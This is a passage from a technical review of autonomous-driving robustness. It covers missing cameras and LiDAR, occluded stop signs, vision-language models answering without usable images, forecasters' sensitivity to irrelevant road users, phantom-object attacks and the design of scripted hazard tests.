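| SOLOFusion, long | 16 frames | 48.5 | 31.6 | 24.9 |
| SOLOFusion, combined | Both | 53.8 | 38.1 | 34.6 |

These tests are severe. Camera Crash removes 61% of the images on average, so much of the drop is unavoidable, and no one would let a car keep driving with five failed cameras. If DETR3D had detected objects in the remaining views as well as before and missed all others, its mAP would have fallen by about 61%. Its NDS would have been about 32, assuming that objects are spread evenly around the car and the matched boxes stayed as accurate. Its actual NDS was 28.6, so the missing views account for most of the loss.

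NDS also makes the losses look smaller than they are, because a detector can miss most objects while still placing the others accurately.

Performance on other tasks fell at least as much. TPVFormer, which predicts what occupies each small volume of space around the car, scored 52.1 with all images, 27.4 under Camera Crash and 22.9 under Frame Lost.

### Does a longer memory help?

Xie and colleagues conclude that using more past frames greatly improves robustness. The models with the lowest errors under Camera Crash and Frame Lost all use past frames, but not every model that uses them did well. The models also differ in their networks, image sizes and training, so the pattern is only a correlation.

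The three versions of SOLOFusion come closer to a controlled comparison, and they don't support a simple rule. Under Frame Lost, where memory should be most useful, the long version kept 51% of its clean score and the short version 56%. The long version still scored higher because its clean score was higher. The combined version had the highest score and kept the largest share of its clean score, but only its training showed rare classes more often. That difference is probably minor, since the same change to DETR3D's training barely affected the share it kept.

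BEVFormer allows a closer comparison because the benchmark also tests the same detector without memory. On clean images, memory raised NDS from 41.3 to 51.7. Averaged over all eight corruptions, it raised NDS from 28.6 to 31.3, so its advantage shrank from 10.4 points to 2.6.

Xie and colleagues fed BEVFormer a series of corrupted frames and compared its internal features with those from clean frames. With memory, the error grew from frame to frame as corrupted features accumulated, but it stayed below the error without memory. However, this comparison favours memory because the reference features came from the model with its memory switched on, so the version without memory would have differed from them even on clean images.

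A test of memory also depends on whether the earlier frames are damaged. PETRv2, which adds an earlier frame to PETR, kept 83% of its score under Camera Crash, far more than any model in the table. RoboBEV contains exactly 866,736 images (6,019 labelled moments × six cameras × eight corruptions × three severities), so it does not include the images recorded between the labelled moments. If PETRv2 took its earlier frame from those images, it received an intact image from a camera that had supposedly failed. The paper does not specify which frames PETRv2 used.

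Memory also had mixed effects in the tests with shifted images and moved cameras. It helped BEVFormer, but StreamPETR lost more performance than PETR, its counterpart without memory. Memory helps most when the earlier frames are better than the current one.

### Losing a particular camera

The effect of a missing camera depends on its position and the task. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, removed one nuScenes camera at a time and measured how well their model, LSS, marked cars on a top-down map. Losing the rear camera hurt most because it has the widest field of view. For mapping lanes and how they connect, *HGeo-TopoMap* (2026) reports the largest loss when the front views are missing. A score for marking cars in all directions understates how much a planner on a motorway needs the front view.

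When Philion and Fidler removed the front camera, LSS extended the lane and road surface into the area that was no longer visible. It also filled in the rest of a car that had only a corner visible in a neighbouring camera. The map became blurrier there, but a planner that reads only the most likely content of each cell would not distinguish these inferred areas from observed ones.

Overlapping cameras should reduce the harm from losing one, but a model has to learn to use the overlap. Two studies tested models on a setup with two front cameras and a fisheye camera on each side, and their results for PETR conflict. *Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026) reports that PETR kept 61.1% of its score with both front cameras off, and that all models lost about half of their score without the left side camera. In *Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV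 Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026), PETR's mAP dropped to 3.86 without the front cameras and dropped less without the left camera.

The second study adapted PETR to fisheye distortion, and this version still scored 17.45 without the front cameras. The results may conflict because the two studies prepared PETR for fisheye images differently. Neither figure reliably shows how well PETR works with side cameras alone until someone repeats both tests with the same trained model.

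### Training with missing cameras

LSS can run with any number of cameras because it adds up their features on the map, so a missing camera contributes nothing. Philion and Fidler trained it with cameras removed at random, a method known as camera dropout. This made the model more robust to missing cameras, and the version trained with one random camera missing from every example did best even when all six worked. They suggest that dropout forces the model to learn how the images from different cameras relate.

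When an LSS model trained on four of six cameras also received images from the other two at test time, the overlap between predicted and true car areas rose from 26.5% to 27.9%.

Four years later, RoboBEV reported less encouraging results after Xie and colleagues added simulated corruptions to the training of five detectors. BEVFormer's score rose from 18.6 to 38.1 in snow, but only from 31.5 to 32.7 under Camera Crash. PETR got slightly worse under both Camera Crash and Frame Lost. These results are compatible with the earlier finding because a model can learn to make better use of the other five cameras when one is missing, but when four or five are missing, most of the scene is not in any image.

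A more demanding kind of training makes the model reconstruct what is missing. *M²-Occ* (2026) describes a method called M-BEV, which hides a camera's entire view and trains the network to rebuild its features from neighbouring cameras and earlier frames. In RoboBEV, pre-training PETR this way raised its score from 23.5 to 27.6 under Camera Crash and from 23.4 to 27.2 under Frame Lost. Its score under motion blur also rose, by 1.7 points, so part of the gain may come from generally better features. *SafeMap* (2025) applies the same idea to road maps. In training, it hides random views, reconstructs them, and corrects the resulting top-down map to match one made from all cameras.

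A model that reconstructs a failed camera's view can fill in the rest of a lorry whose front is visible in the next camera, but not a motorcycle that entered the blind area after the failure. Guesses that are right on average can raise a model's detection score, but the score doesn't show whether the model can distinguish guessed objects from observed ones.

### Losing LiDAR or all cameras

A car with cameras and LiDAR might seem safer because one type of sensor can replace the other. But more sensors also mean more things that can fail. If each of n sensors fails with probability p over some period, the survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the chance of at least one failure as

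1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 12 sensors on the nuScenes car has a 1% probability of failing, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 11.4%. However, a power fault or a splash of mud can disable several sensors at once, which is harder for a model to compensate for than the loss of one.

RoboBEV tested fusion models by turning all camera pixels black or by removing LiDAR points. With no LiDAR points at all, every fusion model scored zero, so the test kept the points in a 90-degree sector ahead of the car. For BEVFusion the mAP values were:

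| Sensors used in training | Sensors working in the test | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | 68.5 |
| Both | LiDAR only | 62.5 |
| LiDAR only | LiDAR only | 64.7 |
| Both | Cameras and the front LiDAR sector | 7.9 |
| Cameras only | Cameras only | 35.6 |

When most of the LiDAR data was missing, BEVFusion did far worse than a version that had never used LiDAR, even though it had more sensor data. Its cameras still worked, but it had learned to use images mainly to supplement LiDAR. This confirms the dependence on LiDAR seen in the tests with stuck sensors. NDS can be misleading here, since BEVFusion's NDS fell by only about half while its mAP fell by 89%.

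The simplest remedy is to keep a separate camera-only detector and switch to it when the LiDAR fails. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) instead builds the fallback into the fusion model by preserving a usable set of image features that faulty LiDAR features cannot overwrite.

### Partly hidden objects

Even when all sensors work, other objects can block their view. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, studied whether a car detects a partly hidden stop sign early enough to stop. They worked at NIST, the US standards institute. Their stopping distance in metres is

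stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 48 km/h (30 mph) with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

One study ran five image detectors on simulated drives in CARLA and averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign and not drop below that level afterwards. A first set of 972 scenarios combined four levels of occlusion with three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and more obstacles.

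Many scenarios caused no problems, but when a parked ambulance partly blocked the sign in clear weather, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and rose above 0.75 only about 13.5 m from the sign. A car at 48 km/h travels 13.4 m during a one-second reaction time, so it would be at the sign before it began to slow down. To stop within 13.5 m, it could approach at no more than about 31 km/h.

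The detector's confidence sometimes fell as the car came closer. For the same ambulance at night in the rain, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.6 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.6 m and passed the threshold a metre later. A planner that brakes only while confidence is high could release the brakes during such a drop. Using information from earlier images could help prevent this, but these detectors process each image separately.

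The type of obstacle seems to matter more than how bad the weather is. In heavy rain and fog with a tree in front of the sign, confidence at the stopping distance was 0.70, far higher than in clear weather with the ambulance. The study does not report what share of the sign each obstacle hid, so its results do not give a threshold such as "half visible". At the study's hardest occlusion level, the obstacle was a fire truck behind the sign, which made the sign harder to pick out but did not cover it.

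Two runs with a real car and a human driver showed similar problems when a person stood partly in front of the sign. At about 16 km/h, confidence passed 0.75 at 28 m but dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 m before recovering. At 40 km/h, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 m. The detectors agreed on the wrong result, so a system that looks only for disagreement between models would not have raised an alarm.

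The test was too lenient in using the stopping distance for a dry road in all scenarios, including those with rain. It was harsh in other respects. The detectors were trained on general images, not driving data, and a mean of 0.75 requires high confidence from nearly all of them. A car may also have the sign on its map. Vassilev and colleagues describe selected cases and do not report how often detection came too late overall. A stop sign is flat, rigid and always the same shape, so the distances do not apply to a pedestrian whose legs are hidden behind a parked car.

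### Allowing for road users that no sensor can see

If a van hides a child completely, the planner has to treat the space behind the van as unknown instead of empty, because a better detector doesn't help. A list of detected boxes has no box there whether the space is hidden or empty, so the planner also needs a map of the areas that the sensors can currently see.

It can then place an imaginary road user at the edge of each hidden area and ask whether the car could still stop if that road user appeared. The simplest rule is to drive no faster than the car can stop within the clear distance ahead. Solving the stopping formula for speed, with a reaction time of one second, gives these limits:

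| Clear distance | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 24 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 20 m | 41 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 40 m | 64 km/h | 42 km/h |

Passing 100 m of parked cars takes about 15 s at 24 km/h, compared with about 7 s at 50 km/h. The limits are also based on hard braking. With f = 0.75, the formula implies a deceleration of about 7.2 m/s², although Vassilev and colleagues describe the stop as comfortable. At a gentler 3 m/s², the limit for a clear distance of 20 m on a dry road falls from 41 to 30 km/h.

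Cutting the reaction time from 1 to 0.5 s recovers some of the lost speed, raising the 20 m limit from 41 to 50 km/h. The car can also move sideways within its lane to see further around the van, which may delay it less than slowing down.

The rule still allows too high a speed if the hidden road user is moving towards the car. On a single-lane road, an oncoming car needs part of the clear distance to stop. If both cars brake equally well, each has only half, so a clear distance of 40 m allows 41 km/h instead of 64 km/h. But a planner that assumes a sprinting pedestrian is behind every parked car could bring traffic to a halt. A planner therefore needs assumptions about how fast hidden road users move and how likely they are to be there, and both its safety and its speed depend on them.

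Earlier frames can rule out some of the imaginary road users. Suppose the car saw that the space behind the van was empty and then lost sight of it. Someone running at 3 m/s could have entered since, but after one second they would be at most 3 m inside the edge, so the rest of the space must still be empty. After two seconds they could be 6 m inside, and soon they could be anywhere in the space. The memory of an empty space therefore becomes unsafe to rely on with time, unlike the memory of a stationary object.

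### Answers without images

A planner can slow down for missing evidence only if the model's output indicates that evidence is missing. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether vision-language models, which take images and a question as input and produce a text answer, do this. Its benchmark, DriveBench, tests 12 models on 20,498 questions about driving scenes, using clean images, images with 15 kinds of corruption, and completely black images.

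One type of question asks how a particular road user is moving and offers three answers, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
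| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Humans reached 93.3% accuracy on clean images and did clearly worse on corrupted ones. Four of the seven models did about as well without any image. The questions include the camera name and the object's position in the image, which is often enough for a good guess. For example, a car in the front camera is usually going straight ahead. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer under every corruption, so its steady score doesn't show that it is robust.

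The other three models did use the images. Two of them scored well below 33% on black images, so they were not guessing at random. They may have declined to answer, which would be correct, but accuracy alone does not distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer.

Xie and colleagues also tested questions that mentioned the image corruption, for example by asking about objects "in the snowy day". Accuracy fell for most models, partly because they began to reply that the question could not be answered from the image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points when the question mentioned a camera failure. These models could often recognise a bad image but rarely reported the problem unless the question mentioned it.

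DriveBench shows that models give plausible answers without evidence, but it does not measure how confident they are. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, did so for five newer models under glare, fog, motion blur and partial blocking of the lens. They report the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is overconfident throughout, adding this error to its accuracy gives its average confidence. If not, the sum is an upper limit. For questions about nuScenes scenes, the sums are:

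| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | Confidence, clean | Confidence, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 93% | 93% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 74% | 78% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 69% | 67% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 59% | 58% |

Glare made four of the five models less accurate, but their confidence seems to have barely changed. A planner that slowed down whenever Qwen3.5's confidence fell would therefore not have reacted to the glare.

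Blocking two to four patches of the lens changed accuracy on the same questions by less than 2 points for four models, but lowered it from 50.0% to 43.6% for Alpamayo, which NVIDIA built for driving. Mammen and colleagues conclude that the models still make some use of degraded images. They did not test black images, so we don't know whether these newer models would also answer when the images show nothing. All five models have at most 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

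Mammen and colleagues then tried a method that strengthens the parts of the image the model attends to most. On nuScenes questions where the lens was partly blocked, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 8.5 points but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 3.8. On a dataset about distances and directions, it made Alpamayo worse even with clean images. They attribute this to questions that depend on movement, because the method can emphasise what is in an image but adds no information about how the scene is changing.

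## Adding or removing road users that should not matter

Most of the road users a model sees do not affect how the car should drive, because they are parked, driving away or on the far side of a barrier. The model's prediction should therefore stay the same when one of them is added or removed, a property called invariance.

### A definition and a set of labels

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, turned this requirement into a test for motion forecasters, which are models that predict where a road user will go over the next few seconds. Let X be the scene, Y the path the human driver took and f the true relation between the two. Removing someone changes the scene by ΔX. That road user is irrelevant ("non-causal" in the paper) if

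f(X + ΔX) = f(X) = Y

A forecaster f̂ is robust if f̂(X + ΔX) = f̂(X) for every such removal.

Suppose a car on a straight street passed a parked car three seconds ago. At 50 km/h, the parked car is now about 40 m behind and makes no difference to how the driver continues. If deleting it from the forecaster's input shortens the predicted path from 100 to 90 m, the prediction depends on the parked car when it shouldn't.

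No one can replay real traffic with one car missing, so Roelofs and colleagues asked people to judge which road users mattered. The labellers watched 20-second drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, with instructions to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as relevant on average.

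### What happened to the forecasts

The researchers then deleted road users from the input of three forecasters, which predicted the path of the recording car. They removed either all the irrelevant road users, a random selection of those equal in number to the relevant ones, all the stationary road users, or all the relevant ones.

Each forecaster proposes six paths. The error, called minADE, is the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Because removal improved some forecasts and worsened others, the main measure ignores the direction of the change:

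mean absolute change = (1/n) · Σ |minADE after removal − minADE before|

| Forecaster | minADE, full scene | minADE, all irrelevant removed | Change, all irrelevant removed | Change, equal number removed | Change, all relevant removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 37.5% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 26.8% | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 25.7% | 10.6% | 31.1% |

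The last three columns give the mean absolute change in minADE as a share of the original minADE. With every irrelevant road user removed, this change was 25% to 38% across all the versions tested. It counts improvements as well as declines, and MultiPath++ improved in 43% of scenes. Average minADE rose by only 2% to 8%, depending on the model.

The error also changed far more than average in a few scenes. In most scenes it changed by 0.1 m or less, but in some it changed by more than a metre, and in the worst by up to 8 m. In one scene, SceneTransformer no longer predicted the right turn that the driver took. In another, some of the paths MultiPath++ predicted turned right in the middle of a straight road.

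Removing all the relevant road users changed the error only slightly more than removing all the irrelevant ones, but there are far fewer relevant ones. When equal numbers were removed, removing relevant ones changed the error almost three times as much. The forecasters had therefore learned to distinguish the two groups to some extent.

### How a distant parked car can affect a forecast

A forecaster learns whatever reduces its error on the training data, including correlations that have nothing to do with why people drive as they do. Suppose drivers turn off the road in 30% of recordings near shopping centres and in 5% of recordings elsewhere. Suppose also that 80% of scenes with many distant parked cars are near a shopping centre, compared with 10% of other scenes. The share of drivers who turn is then

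- with distant parked cars: 0.8 · 30% + 0.2 · 5% = 25%
- without them: 0.1 · 30% + 0.9 · 5% = 7.5%

The parked cars do not affect other road users, but a forecasting model that uses them will predict turns more accurately on similar data. Deleting them cuts the predicted chance of a turn by more than two thirds, although the junction is still on the map.

A remedy from statistics is to estimate the effect within each kind of place and then average over all places:

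P(turn | do(parked cars)) = Σ P(turn | parked cars, place) · P(place)

The "do" means that someone puts the parked cars there rather than just observes them. If a quarter of all scenes are near shopping centres, the result is about 11% with or without the parked cars, so they no longer affect the forecast. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an end-to-end planner with an approximation of this calculation, using a learned dictionary of typical driving contexts, and reports greater robustness to biased data. The method can correct only for contexts in the dictionary.

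Some of the 2022 results fit this explanation. When Roelofs and colleagues trained MultiPath++ for so long that it overfitted, it became more sensitive to the removals. In one scene, it slowed down for no reason after road users were removed. Training on all the data instead of a tenth of it reduced the relative change from 37% to 25%.

Another possible cause is that nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data, which would make them unfamiliar to the forecaster. The forecaster may also infer the edge of the road from parked cars, even though it receives a map. Under all of these explanations, removing more road users would do more harm, so we can't use that pattern to tell them apart.

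Whichever of these explanations is correct, randomly deleting stationary road users during training lowered one model's minADE from 0.900 to 0.819 m and the mean absolute change from 0.226 to 0.183 m. Deleting road users that people had labelled irrelevant reduced the relative change only from 38% to 37%.

### Irrelevant one by one, relevant together

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues object in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) that people labelled the road users individually, while the test removes them in groups. If two pedestrians block the road, removing either one leaves the car blocked, so neither matters individually, but removing both frees the road. In a simulated crowd, a pedestrian often changed course when more than two individually irrelevant neighbours were removed.

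The labels also leave out indirect effects. Roelofs and colleagues expected that, in a queue of five cars, labellers would mark only the one directly in front of the driver, although the first car's braking eventually affects the driver.

To avoid both problems, Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrians and removed them one at a time, so they knew the true effect of each removal. They compared this effect with the change in the forecasts of six models. The discrepancy was 7 to 23 times smaller for irrelevant neighbours than for those with a direct influence. They conclude that the models are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours and that their main weakness is underestimating the influence of relevant ones, especially when that influence is indirect.

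That is only partly reassuring, because a model that ignored everyone would also do very well on irrelevant neighbours. The remaining discrepancy was 8% to 18% of the models' average prediction error. In the Waymo test, removing the smaller number of irrelevant road users changed the error by 8% to 16%. The two studies measure different quantities, one in a crowd and the other in traffic, but their results do not clearly contradict each other.

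The objection weakens the 25% to 38% figure, since that test removes most of the road users at once. It probably matters less for the two pedestrians, because a person watching the scene would likely mark both. The queue is a harder case because the test keeps the car directly in front but removes the cars beyond it. A good forecaster should use those cars to predict that the one in front will soon have to brake, yet the test would count this as a fault.

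A road user can also provide information without influencing anyone. Cars waiting in the next lane suggest that the light is red, even if the driver is watching only the light. But the forecasters in the Waymo test already received the map and the state of the traffic lights, so much of this information was redundant. Neither indirect nor group effects can justify predicting a turn where there is no junction.

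### Newer forecasters

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) repeated the removal test on two newer forecasters, using the same labels. Removing irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while removing relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. The separation is much clearer than in 2022, but the numbers are not strictly comparable because both models trained on only a fifth of the Waymo data.

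Their strongest evidence doesn't depend on human labels. They trained the forecaster QEANet five times on the same nuScenes data, changing only the random seed, and used Shapley values to calculate how much each neighbour helped or harmed the forecast. Shapley values average a road user's effect over many combinations of the others, so they also account for joint effects. If two pedestrians block the road, for example, each gets half the credit.

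The five copies differed on which neighbours were helpful almost as much as if each had picked at random. A single copy gave consistent results when run repeatedly. Since all five were given the same traffic, much of what each had learned about the neighbours must have come from chance in training.

Jost and colleagues also tested giving a forecaster only the neighbours that improved its forecast. QEANet's minADE was 1.12 m with no neighbours, 1.05 m with all of them and 0.96 m with only the helpful ones. They interpret this as evidence that harmful neighbours cancel out much of the benefit of helpful ones. But they chose the helpful neighbours using the recorded path from the same scene, so some of the improvement would appear even if the differences were pure noise. MTR's minADE was 0.893 m with no neighbours, 0.700 m with all of them and 0.695 m with only the helpful ones, so the selection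 hardly mattered for that model.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by holding out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, deleting those road users and testing four forecasters trained on the remaining scenes. Average minADE was 23% to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes, and this time the figure measures a loss of accuracy. However, a simple model that sees no other road users also did 6% worse, and its error at the end of the predicted path was 12% higher, compared with 21% to 27% for the others. Deleting neighbours cannot affect that model, so the held-out scenes must be harder to predict regardless of the deletions.

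Attempts to make forecasters ignore irrelevant neighbours have had modest success. Jost and colleagues added a layer that limits how much information about neighbours the forecaster EDA can use. This reduced EDA's sensitivity to irrelevant road users from 17.0% to 14.8%, but also reduced its sensitivity to relevant ones from 72.7% to 65.6%. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) trains a separate network to identify relevant neighbours and restricts the forecaster to them. This made the forecaster more robust to the removal of neighbours and lowered its mAP, a score for predicted paths, by less than 1%.

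### Checking a relation instead of an answer

A tester often does not know the exact speed or path that a planner should choose, so metamorphic testing checks a relation between two outputs instead. When an irrelevant road user is added or removed, the outputs should match within a tolerance. The 2022 study included such a check, which needs no recorded path. It drew the six predicted paths from each version of the scene on a grid of half-metre cells, then divided the number of cells that both sets covered by the number that either covered.

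The relation can be wrong. If the added object does matter, the test raises a false alarm.

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) reports what happens when the input to PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of road users instead of images, is shuffled. The order of the list has no meaning, so nobody can dispute that shuffling it should change nothing. But the network also receives each entry's place in the list, and shuffling changed the planned speed by 2.0 m/s or more in 1% of cases. It changed the planned path by 1.5 m or more, also in 1% of cases.

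They used these values as tolerances when they removed road users one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes. A road user counted as relevant only if its removal changed the speed or the path by more than shuffling normally does. This avoids many false alarms, but a parked car that makes PlanT drive 1.5 m/s slower for no reason also counts as having no effect. The test also shows only which road users PlanT responds to, not whether it should respond to them.

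Many researchers use a network's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each input, to judge which road users are relevant. With one relevant road user on a straight single-lane road, the best of three such methods identified that road user in 98% of cases. When two were relevant, the method identified only about 48% of them. At its most selective setting, only about a quarter of the road users it identified on straight roads were relevant. A high attention weight on the car ahead is therefore poor evidence that the planner is responding to that car.

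Removing one road user at a time can miss those who hide each other's effect, like the two pedestrians in the road. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) therefore gives the planner one road user at a time. This shows that both pedestrians matter, but it could miss a road user that matters only in combination, such as a car in the next lane that blocks the way around an obstacle.

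### Inserting an irrelevant object

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a simple planner that they wrote to brake for real hazards. They gave it two deliberate faults: it also brakes for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. In 400 synthetic scenes, they added an object well to the side of the car's path and compared the plans with and without it. The planner scored an average of 0.82, where 1 means no change. This average does not show how often an insertion changed the plan.

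The researchers built in the faults, so the score measures how well an audit can find such faults, not how real planners perform. The audit removes each object in turn to measure its influence on the plan, then uses the object's position, speed and class to assess whether it could physically affect the car.

| Rule for flagging an object | Faults found | False alarms among flagged objects |
|---|---|---|
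| Strong influence on the plan | 92% | 66% |
| Could not physically affect the car | 91% | 81% |
| Influence varies with the weather | 20% | 89% |
| Combined score | 89% | 5% |

Flagging objects by influence alone produces many false alarms because real hazards also strongly influence the planner. Hiding the objects flagged by the combined score raised the planner's stability from 0.82 to 0.97. Hiding everything that could not physically affect the car raised it to 0.99 but removed 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never reacted to.

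The researchers then audited SparseDrive, one of the end-to-end planners from the moved-camera tests, on 81 real nuScenes frames. They erased the model's internal features for one road user at a time and recomputed the plan. On average, a relevant road user had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as an irrelevant one. In some frames, though, the most influential irrelevant road user changed the plan as much as a relevant one.

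Hiding the flagged road users changed the L2 error by less than 0.1 m, so the usual score would not reveal this dependence. But nobody labelled these frames, and the audit's geometric rule gives little weight to road users beside or behind the car. A car in the next lane can rule out a lane change, so some of the apparent faults may be sensible reactions.

### Objects that appear for a moment

A planner can also react to something that isn't there. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi et al., 2020) showed this in two commercial driver-assistance systems. Tesla's Autopilot braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road and stopped for a road sign that appeared for a fraction of a second in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye 630, which only warns the driver, issued false notifications. These systems date from 2020 or earlier, so current cars may respond differently.

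As a defence, Nassi and colleagues proposed four small networks that use only the camera's images to check whether an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth look real. A projected pedestrian, for example, has the texture of the road and no depth of its own.

Another defence is to react only to objects that appear in several images in a row. At 10 images a second, an object shown for half a second appears in about five images, so a system that requires six would ignore it. But the system would also react half a second later to a real pedestrian, and at 50 km/h the car travels 6.9 m in that time. A planner can limit the effect of this delay by slowing gently at the first detection and braking hard only when later images confirm it.

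## Inserting hazards that require a response

A planner has to change its plan in time when a car cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes or a pedestrian steps into the lane, but it should ignore a roadside mailbox. Recordings contain few hazards that require a response. According to Li and colleagues' work on safety-critical scenarios, Waymo reports an average of 210,000 km driven per accident. Testers therefore insert hazards themselves.

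### What the tester has to choose

The tester decides which hazard appears, where and when it appears, the order of events, and whether the other road user reacts to the car. Each choice can change the result even if the driving model stays the same.

Some hazards are difficult because they contradict what a model learned about normal traffic. *Challenger* (2025) describes two generated videos shown to UniAD. In one, a car cut in from the left lane and UniAD continued on its path. In the other, a car was overtaking on the right. UniAD predicted that it would turn right, probably because cars in the right lane usually do so in the training data, and did not yield. Two selected examples are not enough to estimate how often such errors occur.

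Timing can matter as much as the type of event, because it can determine whether a careful driver could avoid a collision. Suppose the tested car drives at 10 m/s, and another car at the same speed cuts in 4 m ahead and immediately brakes at 6 m/s². If the tested car brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 0.5 s, it needs a gap of 5 m, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of 3 m/s. If the other car waits two seconds before braking, the tested car can slow down at 1 m/s² in the meantime, which adds more than a metre to the gap and prevents the collision.

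A scripted pedestrian keeps walking whatever the car does, while a real one may stop. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) presents a simulated pedestrian for CARLA that can stop or step back while crossing. This is more realistic, but the pedestrian may prevent a collision that the car did nothing to avoid. A test with reactive pedestrians should therefore also record whether the car braked.

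### When a collision becomes unavoidable

Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h), reacts after t = 0.5 s and brakes at a = 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2a) = 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m

If a pedestrian steps out at a distance D that is too short, the car's speed on reaching the pedestrian is

impact speed = √(v² − 2a · (D − v · t))

| Distance when the pedestrian steps out | Time to collision without braking | Result |
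|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 1.4 s | The car stops 0.7 m short |
| 12 m | 1.2 s | Impact at 4 m/s |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | Impact at 6.3 m/s |
| 8 m | 0.8 s | Impact at 8 m/s |
| 5 m | 0.5 s | Impact at 10 m/s, before braking begins |

The first two rows differ by only 0.2 s. An extra computation delay of 0.1 s would also turn the safe stop at 14 m into an impact at 2 m/s.

A fair pass-or-fail test has to exclude events that no driver could avoid. If half the pedestrians in a test step out 10 m ahead, even a perfect planner that can only brake from 10 m/s fails half the test. The score then says more about the tester's choice of events than about the planner. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the shortest time to collision at which the car can still stop:

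minimum time to collision = t + v / (2a)

This is 1.33 s at 10 m/s and 0.83 s at 4 m/s, so one time limit does not suit all speeds.

Whether an event is avoidable also depends on what the driver could have done earlier. At 9 m/s the car needs only 11.3 m to stop, so a driver who had slowed slightly would have stopped for the pedestrian at 12 m. If a parked van hides part of the pavement, the correct response includes slowing in advance. Swerving may also help if the next lane is free. Before using an event to judge a model, a tester can check whether it is avoidable by having a reference driver attempt it. Unavoidable events can still be useful if the test measures impact speed instead of counting collisions.

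### Scripted events

The simplest way to insert a hazard is to write a script for it. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with a pedestrian who emerges from behind a vehicle. They reconstructed nuScenes streets in 3D, added the vehicle and the pedestrian, and set the timing by working backwards:

1. Choose the time to collision at which the pedestrian first becomes visible, between 1.10 and 2.00 s.
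2. Multiply it by an assumed approach speed to find how far the car's front should be from the crossing point at that moment.
3. Compute when the car will get there, and subtract the time the pedestrian needs to walk out from behind the vehicle. The result is the pedestrian's departure time.
4. Keep only feasible combinations. A rule-based expert drives each one: it slows before the vehicle, brakes for the pedestrian after a reaction delay, stops, and continues once the path is clear.
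5. Make a control scene that is the same except that no pedestrian appears.

For example, with an approach speed of 6 m/s and a time to collision of 1.35 s, the car's front should be 8.1 m from the crossing point. If the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s and has to cover 1.5 m before becoming visible, she starts one second earlier.

The schedule assumes a particular approach speed. If the tested car covers the last 30 m at 8 m/s instead of 6 m/s, it is only 0.8 m from the crossing point when the pedestrian appears. A faster model can therefore be unable to avoid a collision even though the expert passed the same test. A script could instead start the pedestrian when the car reaches a certain point, which would keep the distance constant, but the time to collision would still depend on the car's speed.

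Luo and colleagues ran three models in closed loop on 163 pairs of scenes. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and produce a path. LAW is a camera-based planner without a language model. Each model replanned every 0.5 s. The researchers tested the original models, versions trained on the expert's driving (open-loop training), and versions given two further rounds of closed-loop training.

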